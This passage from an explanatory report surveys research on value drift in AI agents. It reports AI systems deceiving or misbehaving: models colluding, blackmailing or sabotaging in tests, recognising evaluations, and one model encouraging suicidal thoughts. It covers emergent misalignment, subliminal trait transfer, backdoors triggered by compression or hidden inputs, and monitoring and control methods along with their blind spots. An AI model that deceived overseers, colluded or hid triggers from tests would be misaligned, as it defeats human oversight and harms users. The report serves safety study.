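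*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tests whether an agent sticks to a goal in its instructions as new text accumulates. In the simulation, an agent trades shares while messages and news put pressure on it to pursue a different goal. All the models tested drifted to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep to its goal for as long as 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. The agents failed to sell shares that conflicted with the goal more often than they bought the wrong ones.

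Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agents had to maximise profit, and drift was essentially the share of their money in the wrong stocks. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison, all the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted that agent's behaviour. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

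In a harder version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old shares. The instruction stating the goal stayed in their context throughout, so a check of that text would also have passed.

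Long conversations can also affect a model's general character. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, took saved states from a real programming session and asked unrelated questions in a separate branch. Although its weights hadn't changed, a model that would normally say it had no preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. Answers were scored from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant style, and 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after meaningless text of the same length. The change was often present at the earliest point measured, rather than growing steadily, and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect.

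Having a favourite programming language is at most a small change in values, and Ding and colleagues define drift as a change in observable style, whether or not anything deeper has changed. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied more serious cases. They identified a direction in the internal activity of three models that separates the normal assistant character from other characters, such as a ghost or a prophet. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed close to their normal character when helping with programming and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

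In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave models a role to play and then made a harmful request. The further a model had moved from its normal character, the more often it complied, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. That distance therefore accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. The role also mattered, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the normal character but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

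OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges a similar weakness in ChatGPT. The chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer after many more messages.

Text can also change a model's stated opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts, while GPT-5 changed on 1.7% after doing its own research. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since an agent that never responded to arguments would be a poor adviser. Neither the digest nor the size of the shift shows whether a change is reasonable or is value drift.

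These results may or may not refute the premise that unchanged bits mean unchanged goals, depending on what counts as a goal. One could say that a frozen network's goals are its responses to every possible input. Its goals then can't change while its weights stay the same, and a long conversation only reveals how the original would have responded. But nobody can know all those responses, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of even 100 tokens. If an agent's goals are whatever it is pursuing at the moment, they can change in an afternoon while its weights stay the same. The second definition is more useful to the operators, who need to know what the agent is about to do.

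Such changes are at least easy to reverse. If the operators delete the conversation, a frozen agent returns to the exact state they tested, though it also loses everything it learned from the conversation. Gentler remedies can help too. Ding and colleagues found that one short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual style in nearly all the models they measured, though their control tests suggest that the interruption itself may have caused much of the effect. Lu and colleagues kept their models' internal activity within its normal range and cut harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four tests of ability.

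For important decisions, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests consulting a freshly reset copy of the agent that has had no chance to drift. This copy needs some facts to judge the situation, so the operators could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer. The agent that has been doing the work is the obvious source for the briefing, but Menon and colleagues' results suggest that its record could pass its drift on to the copies.

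### An exact copy of a flaw

Exact copying preserves bad dispositions as reliably as good ones. If training has taught the agent to deceive its users in some rare situation, every bit-identical copy will do the same, and every digest check will pass. The flaw may also be deliberate. Kaya mentions research on models built to behave well at full precision and badly after compression. The operators could test such a model, sign it and verify every copy without finding anything wrong. The harmful behaviour would appear only when somebody compressed the model to fit on a smaller machine.

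Identical copies also make the same mistakes. If a thousand deterministic copies receive the same misleading message in the same context, they will all respond the same way. A majority vote among them can't correct the error, just as a vote among five copies of a file can't repair damage that was there before the file was copied. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes voting among systems with slightly different backgrounds. This removes errors that are effectively random, but the majority can still be wrong if training gave all of the systems the same flaw.

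Once somebody finds a flaw, however, digests make it much easier to deal with. Operators can identify and withdraw every copy with the same weights. If they also have signed provenance claims, they can trace the flaw to the data or training step that caused it and find other models from the same source.

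## Checking an agent that has learned

Every check so far has compared an agent with a fixed original, but an agent that works for years has to learn. Suppose the example agent's operators train it each night on that day's work. In the morning the digest doesn't match, which only confirms that the training took place. Error-correcting codes can't help either. As *AGI and Lock-in* points out, they don't guard against changes that arise from processing data correctly, and the changes from training are of this kind. After each night's training, the operators still need to know whether the agent's values have changed.

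According to the paper, it is plausible that learning would hardly ever change an AI system's goals. Human goals shift with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because this helped our ancestors survive. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could leave out the mechanisms that cause such shifts. Nobody understands training that well yet, and experiments since 2025 show that it can change a language model's behavior in ways its trainers didn't intend.

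### Unintended effects of training

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further on a small set of examples). The examples showed an assistant supplying code with security holes without warning the user (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code didn't do this. In the original tests, neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

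*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four large models it tested, though earlier researchers found no such effect in Qwen3-32B. Among the open-source models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, those that were better aligned at the start tended to worsen more. They also had further to fall, but the result suggests that good alignment before training doesn't guarantee that a model will stay aligned afterwards.

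Operators can try to prevent such accidents by inspecting the training data. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered, shows why this may not be enough. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated and extended the experiment:

1. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or person.
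2. The teacher continued thousands of number sequences.
3. A filter discarded everything except correctly formatted lists of numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. They asked the student for its favourite.

A Qwen2.5-7B student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B, and a few preferences moved in the opposite direction. Given one number sequence from a teacher with a preference and one ordinary sequence, a simple classifier trained to tell them apart would identify them correctly 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

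A better statistical test might detect more. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) generated artificial sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, a family of small models, these sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, so the teacher's preference had left a trace in how often each number appeared. In OLMo, another family, they produced only 5% to 36%.

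An agent that learns from its own copies' output is especially likely to pick up their traits, because traits pass most easily between identical models. When Tang and colleagues used the same Pythia model as teacher and student, in 97% of runs the student had a stronger preference than every control model. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, this happened in 14% of runs, and the preferences were much weaker.

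The trait can also survive many rounds of copying. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to love owls and then built chains of ten students, each trained only on the numbers its predecessor had written. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers to questions about animals, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model, before this training, never mentioned them in 300 answers. The trait faded slowly and didn't build up. But two of the three chains were chosen because they were likely to transmit it. Each student also started from a fresh copy of the original model, so an agent that trains the same weights every night might behave differently.

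### Learning from a record of past results

Some agents learn by keeping a record of what they did and how it turned out, without any change to their weights. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied whether such experience can override an agent's training. In one experiment, an agent solved mathematical problems either with a programming tool, for a penalty of 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, for a penalty of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers first trained the agent to use the tool, then gave it easy problems that it could solve without the tool and added the results to its prompt.

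After five rounds, the agent's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. Han and colleagues describe this as drift towards self-interest. But under the game's scoring, the agent's average return on a hard problem also fell, from about 2.5 points to 2.0. The agent seems to have learned the wrong lesson from the easy problems rather than found a selfish strategy that earned more points.

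In another experiment, eight agents played a game in which collusion benefited them only if enough of them took part. When four were enough, training against collusion initially cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate rose again as the agents saw collusion succeed. When six or eight had to join in, early attempts usually failed and collusion faded. The agents may have changed their estimate of whether collusion would benefit them rather than their goals, but their operators would have to deal with the same behavior either way.

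### Going back to a snapshot

The simplest remedy for drift is to restore the agent to a snapshot the operators have already tested. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests doing this often. The agent then has less time to change, and the operators can concentrate on testing its responses to short inputs. Loading the example agent's terabyte of weights takes about 15 minutes from an ordinary disk or 80 seconds over a fast network link, and the operators can check the digest to confirm that they have the right version.

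Snapshots also help operators find the cause of a change. Saving one every night for a year takes 365 terabytes of storage. If a test then shows that the agent has become dishonest, the operators can test the snapshot from the middle of the year, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Nine tests are enough to find the night of the change, as long as the dishonesty persisted once it began. The operators can then examine that night's training data.

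A reset removes what the agent has learned along with any drift, which may set it back far more than the loading time does if its rivals keep learning. The operators could keep new facts in a searchable file and reset only the weights, but Han and colleagues found that a record of experience can itself change an agent's conduct. A reset also restores any flaw in the snapshot. *AGI and Lock-in* adds the ethical objection that frequently resetting human minds would be a serious wrong, and that the welfare of AI systems might matter too.

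### Freezing most of the weights

The operators could instead let the agent learn in a small, separate set of weights and keep the rest frozen. This works well for the chess program, whose scoring file can stay fixed while the search improves. For language models, the usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W₀ is a frozen table of weights, the trained model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are much smaller tables that training adjusts, r is the adapter's rank, which sets their size, and α controls how strongly the adapter affects the result. If W₀ has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 adds only 160,000, or 0.16% as many. The operators can hash W₀ as often as they like, and its digest will always match.

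A small adapter is enough to change a model's values. In the Trump experiment, the student learned through a rank-8 adapter, and all its original weights stayed frozen. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) split such adapters into their mathematical components. At ranks below 64, the strongest component alone produced most of the effect. In a table of the size above, one component takes about 20,000 numbers. A digest that covers more than 99.9% of the weights may therefore give almost no evidence about whether the agent still has the same values.

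Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, since in their experiments it disappeared when they trained all the weights. If so, freezing most of an agent's weights could make this kind of drift more likely. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect by training all the weights of a small model, so although the training method matters, training every weight doesn't rule out the problem.

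An adapter has practical advantages. Operators can switch it off to see what the agent would have done without it, and they can undo the learning by deleting a small file. They can also study it more closely than a trillion changed weights. Nief and colleagues switched their adapters on and off at individual words and found that most of the effect came from the word "Qwen" in the model's standard system prompt. With a different prompt, the effect usually weakened or disappeared.

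Hashing can also help to verify the training process. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a way to check a model's answers, in which a protected program repeats a few parts of the calculation. The same method works for training. It can show that a cloud provider used the agreed data and settings without adding examples of its own, but not that the agreed data were harmless. The insecure-code experiment would pass this check if the customer had supplied the insecure code.

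### The price of testing behaviour

If the operators can't tell from the weights whether the agent's values have changed, they can put it in many situations and see what it does. Suppose it fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the operators can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Vo and colleagues used a slightly more cautious method for their original model. It never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so they put its rate below 1.3%, where the simple rule gives 1%.

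To lower the bound to one in a million, the operators need three million trials. If the agent writes 1,000 tokens in each, that comes to three billion tokens. The example agent would take about two years to write them one conversation at a time. If its 16 accelerators can run 100 conversations at once without slowing any of them down, it would take about a week.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Tokens | Time | Share of each day, if the agent trains nightly |
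|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million | 10 minutes | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 million | 1.7 hours | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 million | 17 hours | 72% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 billion | 7.2 days | 720% |

Hashing the weights takes between 0.16 and 1.25 seconds, while the strictest test in the table takes between half a million and four million times as long. This is tolerable for a frozen agent because one test covers every exact copy. An agent that trains every night would need a new test each day, and more than seven times the hardware it runs on to keep up.

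These figures don't include the work of judging the answers. If another model judges them and wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, the strictest test will produce about 300 false alarms for people to investigate.

Small changes are also hard to detect. Suppose the agent fails in one trial in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate by the usual statistical standard, the operators need about 23,500 trials of each version. A failure rate that grows by 1% a night will double in 70 nights, but a test of that size won't detect any single night's change. The operators should therefore compare each new version with the original snapshot as well as with the previous night's.

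### When the tests miss the problem

The 3/n rule applies only to situations like those in the test. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good conduct. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the researchers told the models to format their answers as Python code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. More trials with ordinary questions would not have revealed these higher rates.

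The trigger can be a harmless topic. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's real conversations involves fishing and the agent fails in 8.7% of those. Its overall failure rate is then about nine in a million, and the operators would need about 345,000 realistic conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

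Further training on 10,000 good examples eliminated most misaligned answers in GPT-4o models that had learned from insecure code. With the Python format, the models still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that format.

Operators may also test for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference sometimes strengthens a different preference in the student more than the original one. A test for the teacher's trait could then find little change.

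A capable agent may recognise a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk transcript, says Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests because it had realised they were tests. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that testers who are at least as capable as the agent could spot any clue that might reveal a test. But an agent that has learned a lot may know things its testers don't.

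The paper also describes inputs that testers can't produce. An agent could behave well until somebody shows it the two prime factors of a particular number hundreds of digits long. It can recognise the factors by multiplying them, but testers who can't factor the number will never trigger the bad behaviour. The paper proposes supervising the agent whenever it meets a kind of input that nobody could have tested, and looking for the intention inside the network.

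Training an agent to do well on a test can make the test less informative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to temptations such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a rival's research. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. But separate automated audits showed no corresponding improvement from training so close to the test. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

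Training that was less similar to the temptations worked better. Training the model on conversations in which it advised users about their own ethical dilemmas matched the best result on the temptations with less than a twentieth of the data, and gave the best overall result on the audits. On the temptations alone, the two methods would have looked about equally good. Operators therefore need some tests that play no part in training and don't resemble the training examples.

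Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in the insecure-code experiments, narrow training had broad effects. Operators can't yet tell from a set of training examples how broadly it will change an agent's behaviour, so they have to test widely even after training that seems limited or beneficial.

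Good values can survive further training in some conditions. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The benefits persisted, but the reinforcement learning itself aimed to make the models harmless. In a report on automated alignment research, Anthropic says it didn't test whether improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is closer to what a working agent would go through.

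### Measuring traits inside the network

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025) uses them to look for character traits. As Vo and colleagues describe the method, researchers prompt a model to write some responses that show a trait and others that don't. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. This gives them a direction associated with the trait, which they can use to measure the trait and to strengthen it.

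Vo and colleagues used a similar method to compare models. They found the direction in which activations moved when they trained a model to love owls, and then measured how far a student had moved the same way:

score = v · (h_student − h_original)

Here v is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and each h is a model's activations for the same prompt. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For example, suppose each list has only two numbers, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the student's activations have moved by (2, 1). The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If they have moved by (−4, 3), the change is larger, but the score is zero because none of it is in the direction of the trait.

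Once researchers know which direction to measure, checking it every night takes very little computation. Vo and colleagues used 20 prompts, and the model only had to read them. The example agent could process 20 short prompts together in well under a second, about as fast as it could hash its weights.

The measurement also detected a trait that a behavioural test missed. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt that the students had seen in training, the tenth students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their scores were still positive for every prompt. The researchers then added the students' change in activations to the original model, which mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers even without the system prompt. This showed that the students had kept the trait in a form that could still affect behaviour.

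But Vo and colleagues knew which trait they were looking for and had models with that trait to compare. The example agent's operators would have neither advantage if training had changed it in an unexpected way. Directions built from the original model alone were less reliable. One gave unclear results by the tenth generation, and a decoy direction unrelated to owls gave positive scores about as large as those from a real one. The method can also miss real changes, as it did with Kadadekar's compressed models that had largely stopped refusing.

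If researchers find the right direction, they may be able to remove the trait as well as detect it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that adding a single direction to a model's activations reproduced a transmitted trait, and that removing that direction eliminated nearly all of the effect. Researchers might also be able to use internal measurements to spot a risk before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could help predict its alignment on particular questions afterwards.

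Operators may come to depend more on such methods. It is easier to learn why an agent acts by reading its written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. His team now prioritizes methods that inspect activations directly.

### Supervision by unchanged copies

An unchanged copy of the agent can supervise the one that has learned. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes a hierarchy in which the systems that have changed least check those that have changed most. For example, one copy might research a problem for months while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new design. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could stop the researcher from doing anything catastrophic.

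A supervisor needs some way to distinguish value drift from a sensible response to new information. The paper suggests three signs of drift:

- The agent's wishes clearly contradict the values it started with.
- An unchanged copy hears an accurate summary of the agent's plans and is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken.
- The agent's conclusions depend on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

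Operators can test for the last sign by giving several fresh copies the same facts in different orders. If the copies disagree, something other than the facts has influenced their answers, although the operators won't know which answer is right.

For an agent with complicated values, the paper recommends splitting the supervisors' task. A small group of carefully protected systems would interpret the values. Supervisors would then check that each working agent knows roughly what the interpreters would say and is trying to follow it. This is easier than checking whether two minds share all their values, because the supervisors can compare the agent's prediction with the interpreters' answer. Splitting the task also makes the interpreters a single point of failure, so the paper suggests having several groups that settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

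Supervision takes more compute than checking a digest but less than a strict behavioural test. If an unchanged copy of the agent reads every 500-token action and writes a 50-token verdict, the verdicts alone add about 10% to the number of tokens written. Operators can reduce this by checking only important actions, but they may then miss a harmful one that looked routine.

The unchanged copy has the same weaknesses the agent had when the operators took the snapshot, so an argument that misled the agent might mislead the supervisor too. Transparency tools might let a supervisor detect a change in the agent's goals without reading the argument that caused it. The supervisor may also reject good decisions because it lacks the knowledge behind them. As the agent learns more, the operators have to let it act on reasons its supervisor can't follow, limit it to what the supervisor understands, or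 update the supervisor and then check the updated version too.

*AGI and Lock-in* mentions the extreme solution of avoiding any information or philosophical idea that makes the systems disagree, and even stopping technological progress. An institution that controls the world could do this without being overtaken, but an agent with competitors probably couldn't.

### Proofs about a successor

A proof could in principle replace millions of tests. Before changing itself, an agent would have to prove that the new version will still pursue the original goal, and a simple program would check the proof. Checking a finished proof is usually quick, so this step might take little more computation than hashing, but the proof is hard to state and find.

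*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) identifies a basic obstacle. It considers an agent that acts only when it can prove that an action is acceptable, and that wants to build a successor that works the same way. To approve the successor without predicting its every action, the agent has to trust the successor's proofs. But by Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" can already prove S. A system that trusted all its own proofs in this way could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

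The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because it can show that the weaker system is reliable. That successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, and after enough generations the agents could prove very little. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described some partial solutions, each with drawbacks.

An agent can avoid this obstacle by proving something more limited. The chess program could prove that a faster search routine always chooses the same move as the old one. The larger problem for the language model is that nobody can write down what to prove. A proof that the model will remain honest needs a mathematical definition of honesty that covers every conversation, as well as a way to reason about a trillion weights.

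Goertzel proposes to prove a weaker claim, that drift will stay within a limit. In his framework, a system has a measurable distance from holding its goal securely. Learning and damage increase this distance, and repair processes reduce it. If, for example, each night's training adds at most one unit and repair then removes half of the total, the distance never exceeds two units, however many nights the agent trains. If repair removes nothing, a thousand nights can add a thousand units, even though each night's change looks harmless. Before each change, the system would check whether it had recovered enough from the last one.

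Goertzel designed this for systems that keep each core value in a marked region of a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts and concepts), where a program can count missing or broken links. The language model has no such region, so its operators would have to use behavioural tests or activations to estimate the distance, and the limit would be only as reliable as those measurements.

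## How strongly selection acts against a cheap check

A strict behavioural test can take more computing time than a learning agent's own work, while an hourly digest of the agent's weights takes at most 0.035% of its time. Whether either check survives competition depends on how quickly agents that skip it would replace agents that run it, which simple formulas from population genetics can estimate.

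### How fast skipping spreads

Suppose a market contains two variants of an agent, identical except that one runs a check and the other skips it. The agents spend their earnings on copies of themselves, and a generation is the time an average agent needs to pay for one copy. Skipping leaves more time for paid work, so the skipping variant grows faster by a proportion s per generation, called its selection coefficient. The odds of skipping are the number of agents that skip divided by the number that check, and they grow exponentially:

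odds after t generations = starting odds × e^(st)

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of agents, so it applies both to a growing market and to one with a fixed number of places.

If one agent in a million skips the check at first, the odds of skipping it must grow about a millionfold before half the agents do. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so this takes 13.8/s generations.

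| Check that the variant skips | s | Generations until half skip | Time, if a generation is one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly digest, faster hashing | 0.000045 | 307,000 | 840 years |
| Hourly digest, slower hashing | 0.00035 | 39,000 | 108 years |
| Repeating 1% of actions | 0.01 | 1,400 | 3.8 years |
| A check that takes a fifth of output | 0.2 | 69 | 10 weeks |

The change is hard to notice for most of the 39,000 generations. Two-thirds of the way through, only about 1% of the agents skip the digest.

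The table assumes that an agent with 1% more output makes 1% more copies. The effect is larger when profit margins are thin. If an agent earns 100 and spends 95 on hardware and electricity, it has 5 left for copies. Skipping a check that costs 0.035 then raises that surplus by 0.7%, which cuts the 39,000 generations to about 2,000. The cost of a check therefore has to be small compared with what an agent can spend on growth, which may be much less than what it earns.

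### When chance hides the difference

The formula also leaves out luck. An agent might lose its only customer before it can pay for a copy, whether or not it runs checks. Biologists call random changes in how common a variant is genetic drift, which is unrelated to value drift. According to *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021), a textbook chapter on the evolution of cells, a new variant with a single carrier in a population of constant size has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation. An advantage of 10% lowers this only to 33%.

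The chapter also gives the probability P that a new variant eventually takes over the whole population. For N individuals that each carry one copy of their genes, the closest match to a population of agents, it is

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

For a variant with no advantage, P is 1/N. With the slower hourly digest, s is 0.00035, so a single agent that skips the check has a 0.14% chance of taking over a population of a thousand, compared with 0.10% for a variant with no advantage. In a population of a million, its chance is 0.07%, which is 700 times the chance without the advantage.

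As a rough rule, drift outweighs an advantage when N × s is below one. That boundary is at about 2,900 agents for the slower hourly digest and at five agents for a check that takes a fifth of output. A check that takes very little output can therefore be close to neutral in a small market and at a real disadvantage in a large one. Suppose one new copy in a million skips the digest. Among a thousand agents, the first skipper whose descendants eventually take over will appear after about 720,000 generations on average. Among a million agents, about one new skipper appears per generation, and the average wait falls to about 1,400 generations.

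Drift doesn't protect a check forever. Without selection, a variant that lacks the check and arises in one copy in a million will replace the original after about a million generations on average, whatever the population size. A check may also be easier to lose than to regain. In *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues point out that there are many ways to break a gene that keeps DNA copying accurate and few ways to repair it, although they find little direct evidence that changes in mutation rate are more often increases than decreases.

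The N in these calculations is usually much smaller than the number of individuals. An average bacterial species has around 10²¹ members, but according to *The Population-Genetic Environment*, no species behaves genetically as if it had more than about 10⁹. One reason is that a gene's fate depends on the other genes it is attached to. Similarly, if agents copy themselves whole, a check with an overhead of 0.035% may spread because the agents that run it also happen to be 1% better at programming.

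If 50 companies run a million agents between them and each company chooses one version for all its agents, the number of independent competitors is closer to 50 than to a million. Selection could then have little effect on an advantage below about 2%, and it would not eliminate an hourly digest for a long time.

### What a check earns back

A check also catches faults, and an agent with damaged weights may do worse work and pay for fewer copies. Let e be the share of agents that suffer, in each generation, an error the check would have caught. Let h be the proportion by which such an error slows growth, and c the cost of the check, measured the same way. If the damage lasts for one generation, the check pays for itself when

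e × h > c

For example, if errors affect one agent in 1,000 and slow it by 10%, e × h is 0.0001. That is less than the 0.00035 lost to the slower hourly digest, so agents that skip the digest will still grow faster.

But a damaged agent makes damaged copies, so the harm can last much longer. Biologists have worked this out for mutators, gene variants that raise the mutation rate of their carriers. According to *The Population-Genetic Environment*, a mutator's disadvantage is the product of three numbers: the extra harmful mutations per generation, the harm each one does, and the number of generations for which a mutation stays with the mutator. In sexual species, mutations soon end up in different individuals from the mutator, so its disadvantage is roughly the cost of a single generation's mutations, as *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains. In asexual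 species, they stay together until selection removes both, which takes about 1/h generations. The harm then cancels out:

e × h × (1/h) = e

Agents that copy themselves whole resemble asexual organisms. In the example, each error lasts about ten generations, and the check saves its lineage 0.001 of growth per generation, nearly three times the growth lost to running it. If the errors slowed growth by only 1%, each would last about a hundred generations and the saving would be the same. Selection alone can therefore preserve a digest check if growth-slowing errors affect more than about one agent in 3,000 per generation.

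Accidental errors are much rarer than that. With the error-correcting code described earlier and daily repairs, the example agent has about 0.00002 wrong bits a day. If a generation is one day, catching accidental errors gives a benefit of at most 0.00002, about a seventeenth of the disadvantage of computing the slower hourly digest. Because copying is reliable, the check needs few resources, but it also has very few errors to catch. Computing one digest a day instead of 24 would reduce the disadvantage to at most 0.000014, so the benefit could just outweigh it.

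Something similar happens in cells, which have several layers of error correction. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* notes that selection acts on the total error rate, so an improvement in one layer can weaken selection on the others. *The Population-Genetic Environment* uses similar reasoning to explain why proofreading and repair are much more error-prone than the main copying step. They handle far fewer letters of DNA, so their mistakes do less damage overall.

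Error correction doesn't make intrusions less frequent, or stop people from loading the wrong version as often. If sabotage would otherwise slow down one agent in 1,000 per generation, an hourly digest is well worth computing. Selection may preserve digest checks more because of attackers than because of faulty hardware.

Some errors change an agent's goals without making it less competent. Suppose one makes the agent careless about its users' privacy but no slower at its work. Then h is zero, and catching the error does nothing for growth. If carelessness makes the agent faster, the check also deprives its lineage of that gain. A check that catches only such errors is purely a disadvantage in competition, however much the agent's makers may value it.

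A digest covers the whole file, and a language model's weights hold both its skills and its values. If competition keeps the digest because it protects the skills, the digest also protects the values with no extra computation. Even the chess program would save less than a microsecond per move by leaving its scoring file out of the digest. If each move takes a second, s is below one in a million, which is too small for selection to act on unless the population is enormous. Biologists have made a similar argument about genes. Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) argue that drift rules out the proposal that selection adjusts each gene's mutation rate separately, and *The Population-Genetic Environment* adds that the differences between genes are too small for selection to favour them.

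Tests of honesty or loyalty measure little else, so selection doesn't preserve them for other benefits. They also take the most resources of any check, so selection acts against them far more strongly than against a digest.

Customers can change this by refusing to deal with agents that skip a check. If those customers supply 1% of an agent's work, skipping the check reduces its output by 1%, nearly thirty times the reduction from running the slower hourly digest. But agents can then also gain by pretending to check. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a population in which people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. He shows that if deceiving the evaluators adds to an AI's success on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both deception and ability. He suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead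 of human judgment. A matching digest is an objective criterion, unlike an impression that an agent is honest in conversation.

### Where skipping variants come from

Selection can favour agents that skip a check only if some agents already skip it. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) applies the argument from exact copying to language models and adds that a model can lower its own mutation rate to zero, which no organism can do.

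Exact copying preserves the checking code along with everything else, so agents very rarely start skipping the check by accident. Suppose that code takes up 10 kilobytes, about one hundred-millionth of the example agent. At 0.00002 wrong bits a day, a given agent has about a 2 × 10⁻¹³ chance per day of an error in its checking code. Among a million agents, this will happen about once in 14,000 years, and most such errors would crash the program rather than cleanly remove the check. By comparison, *The Population-Genetic Environment* reports that strong mutators arise in the bacterium *E. coli* about five times per million cell divisions.

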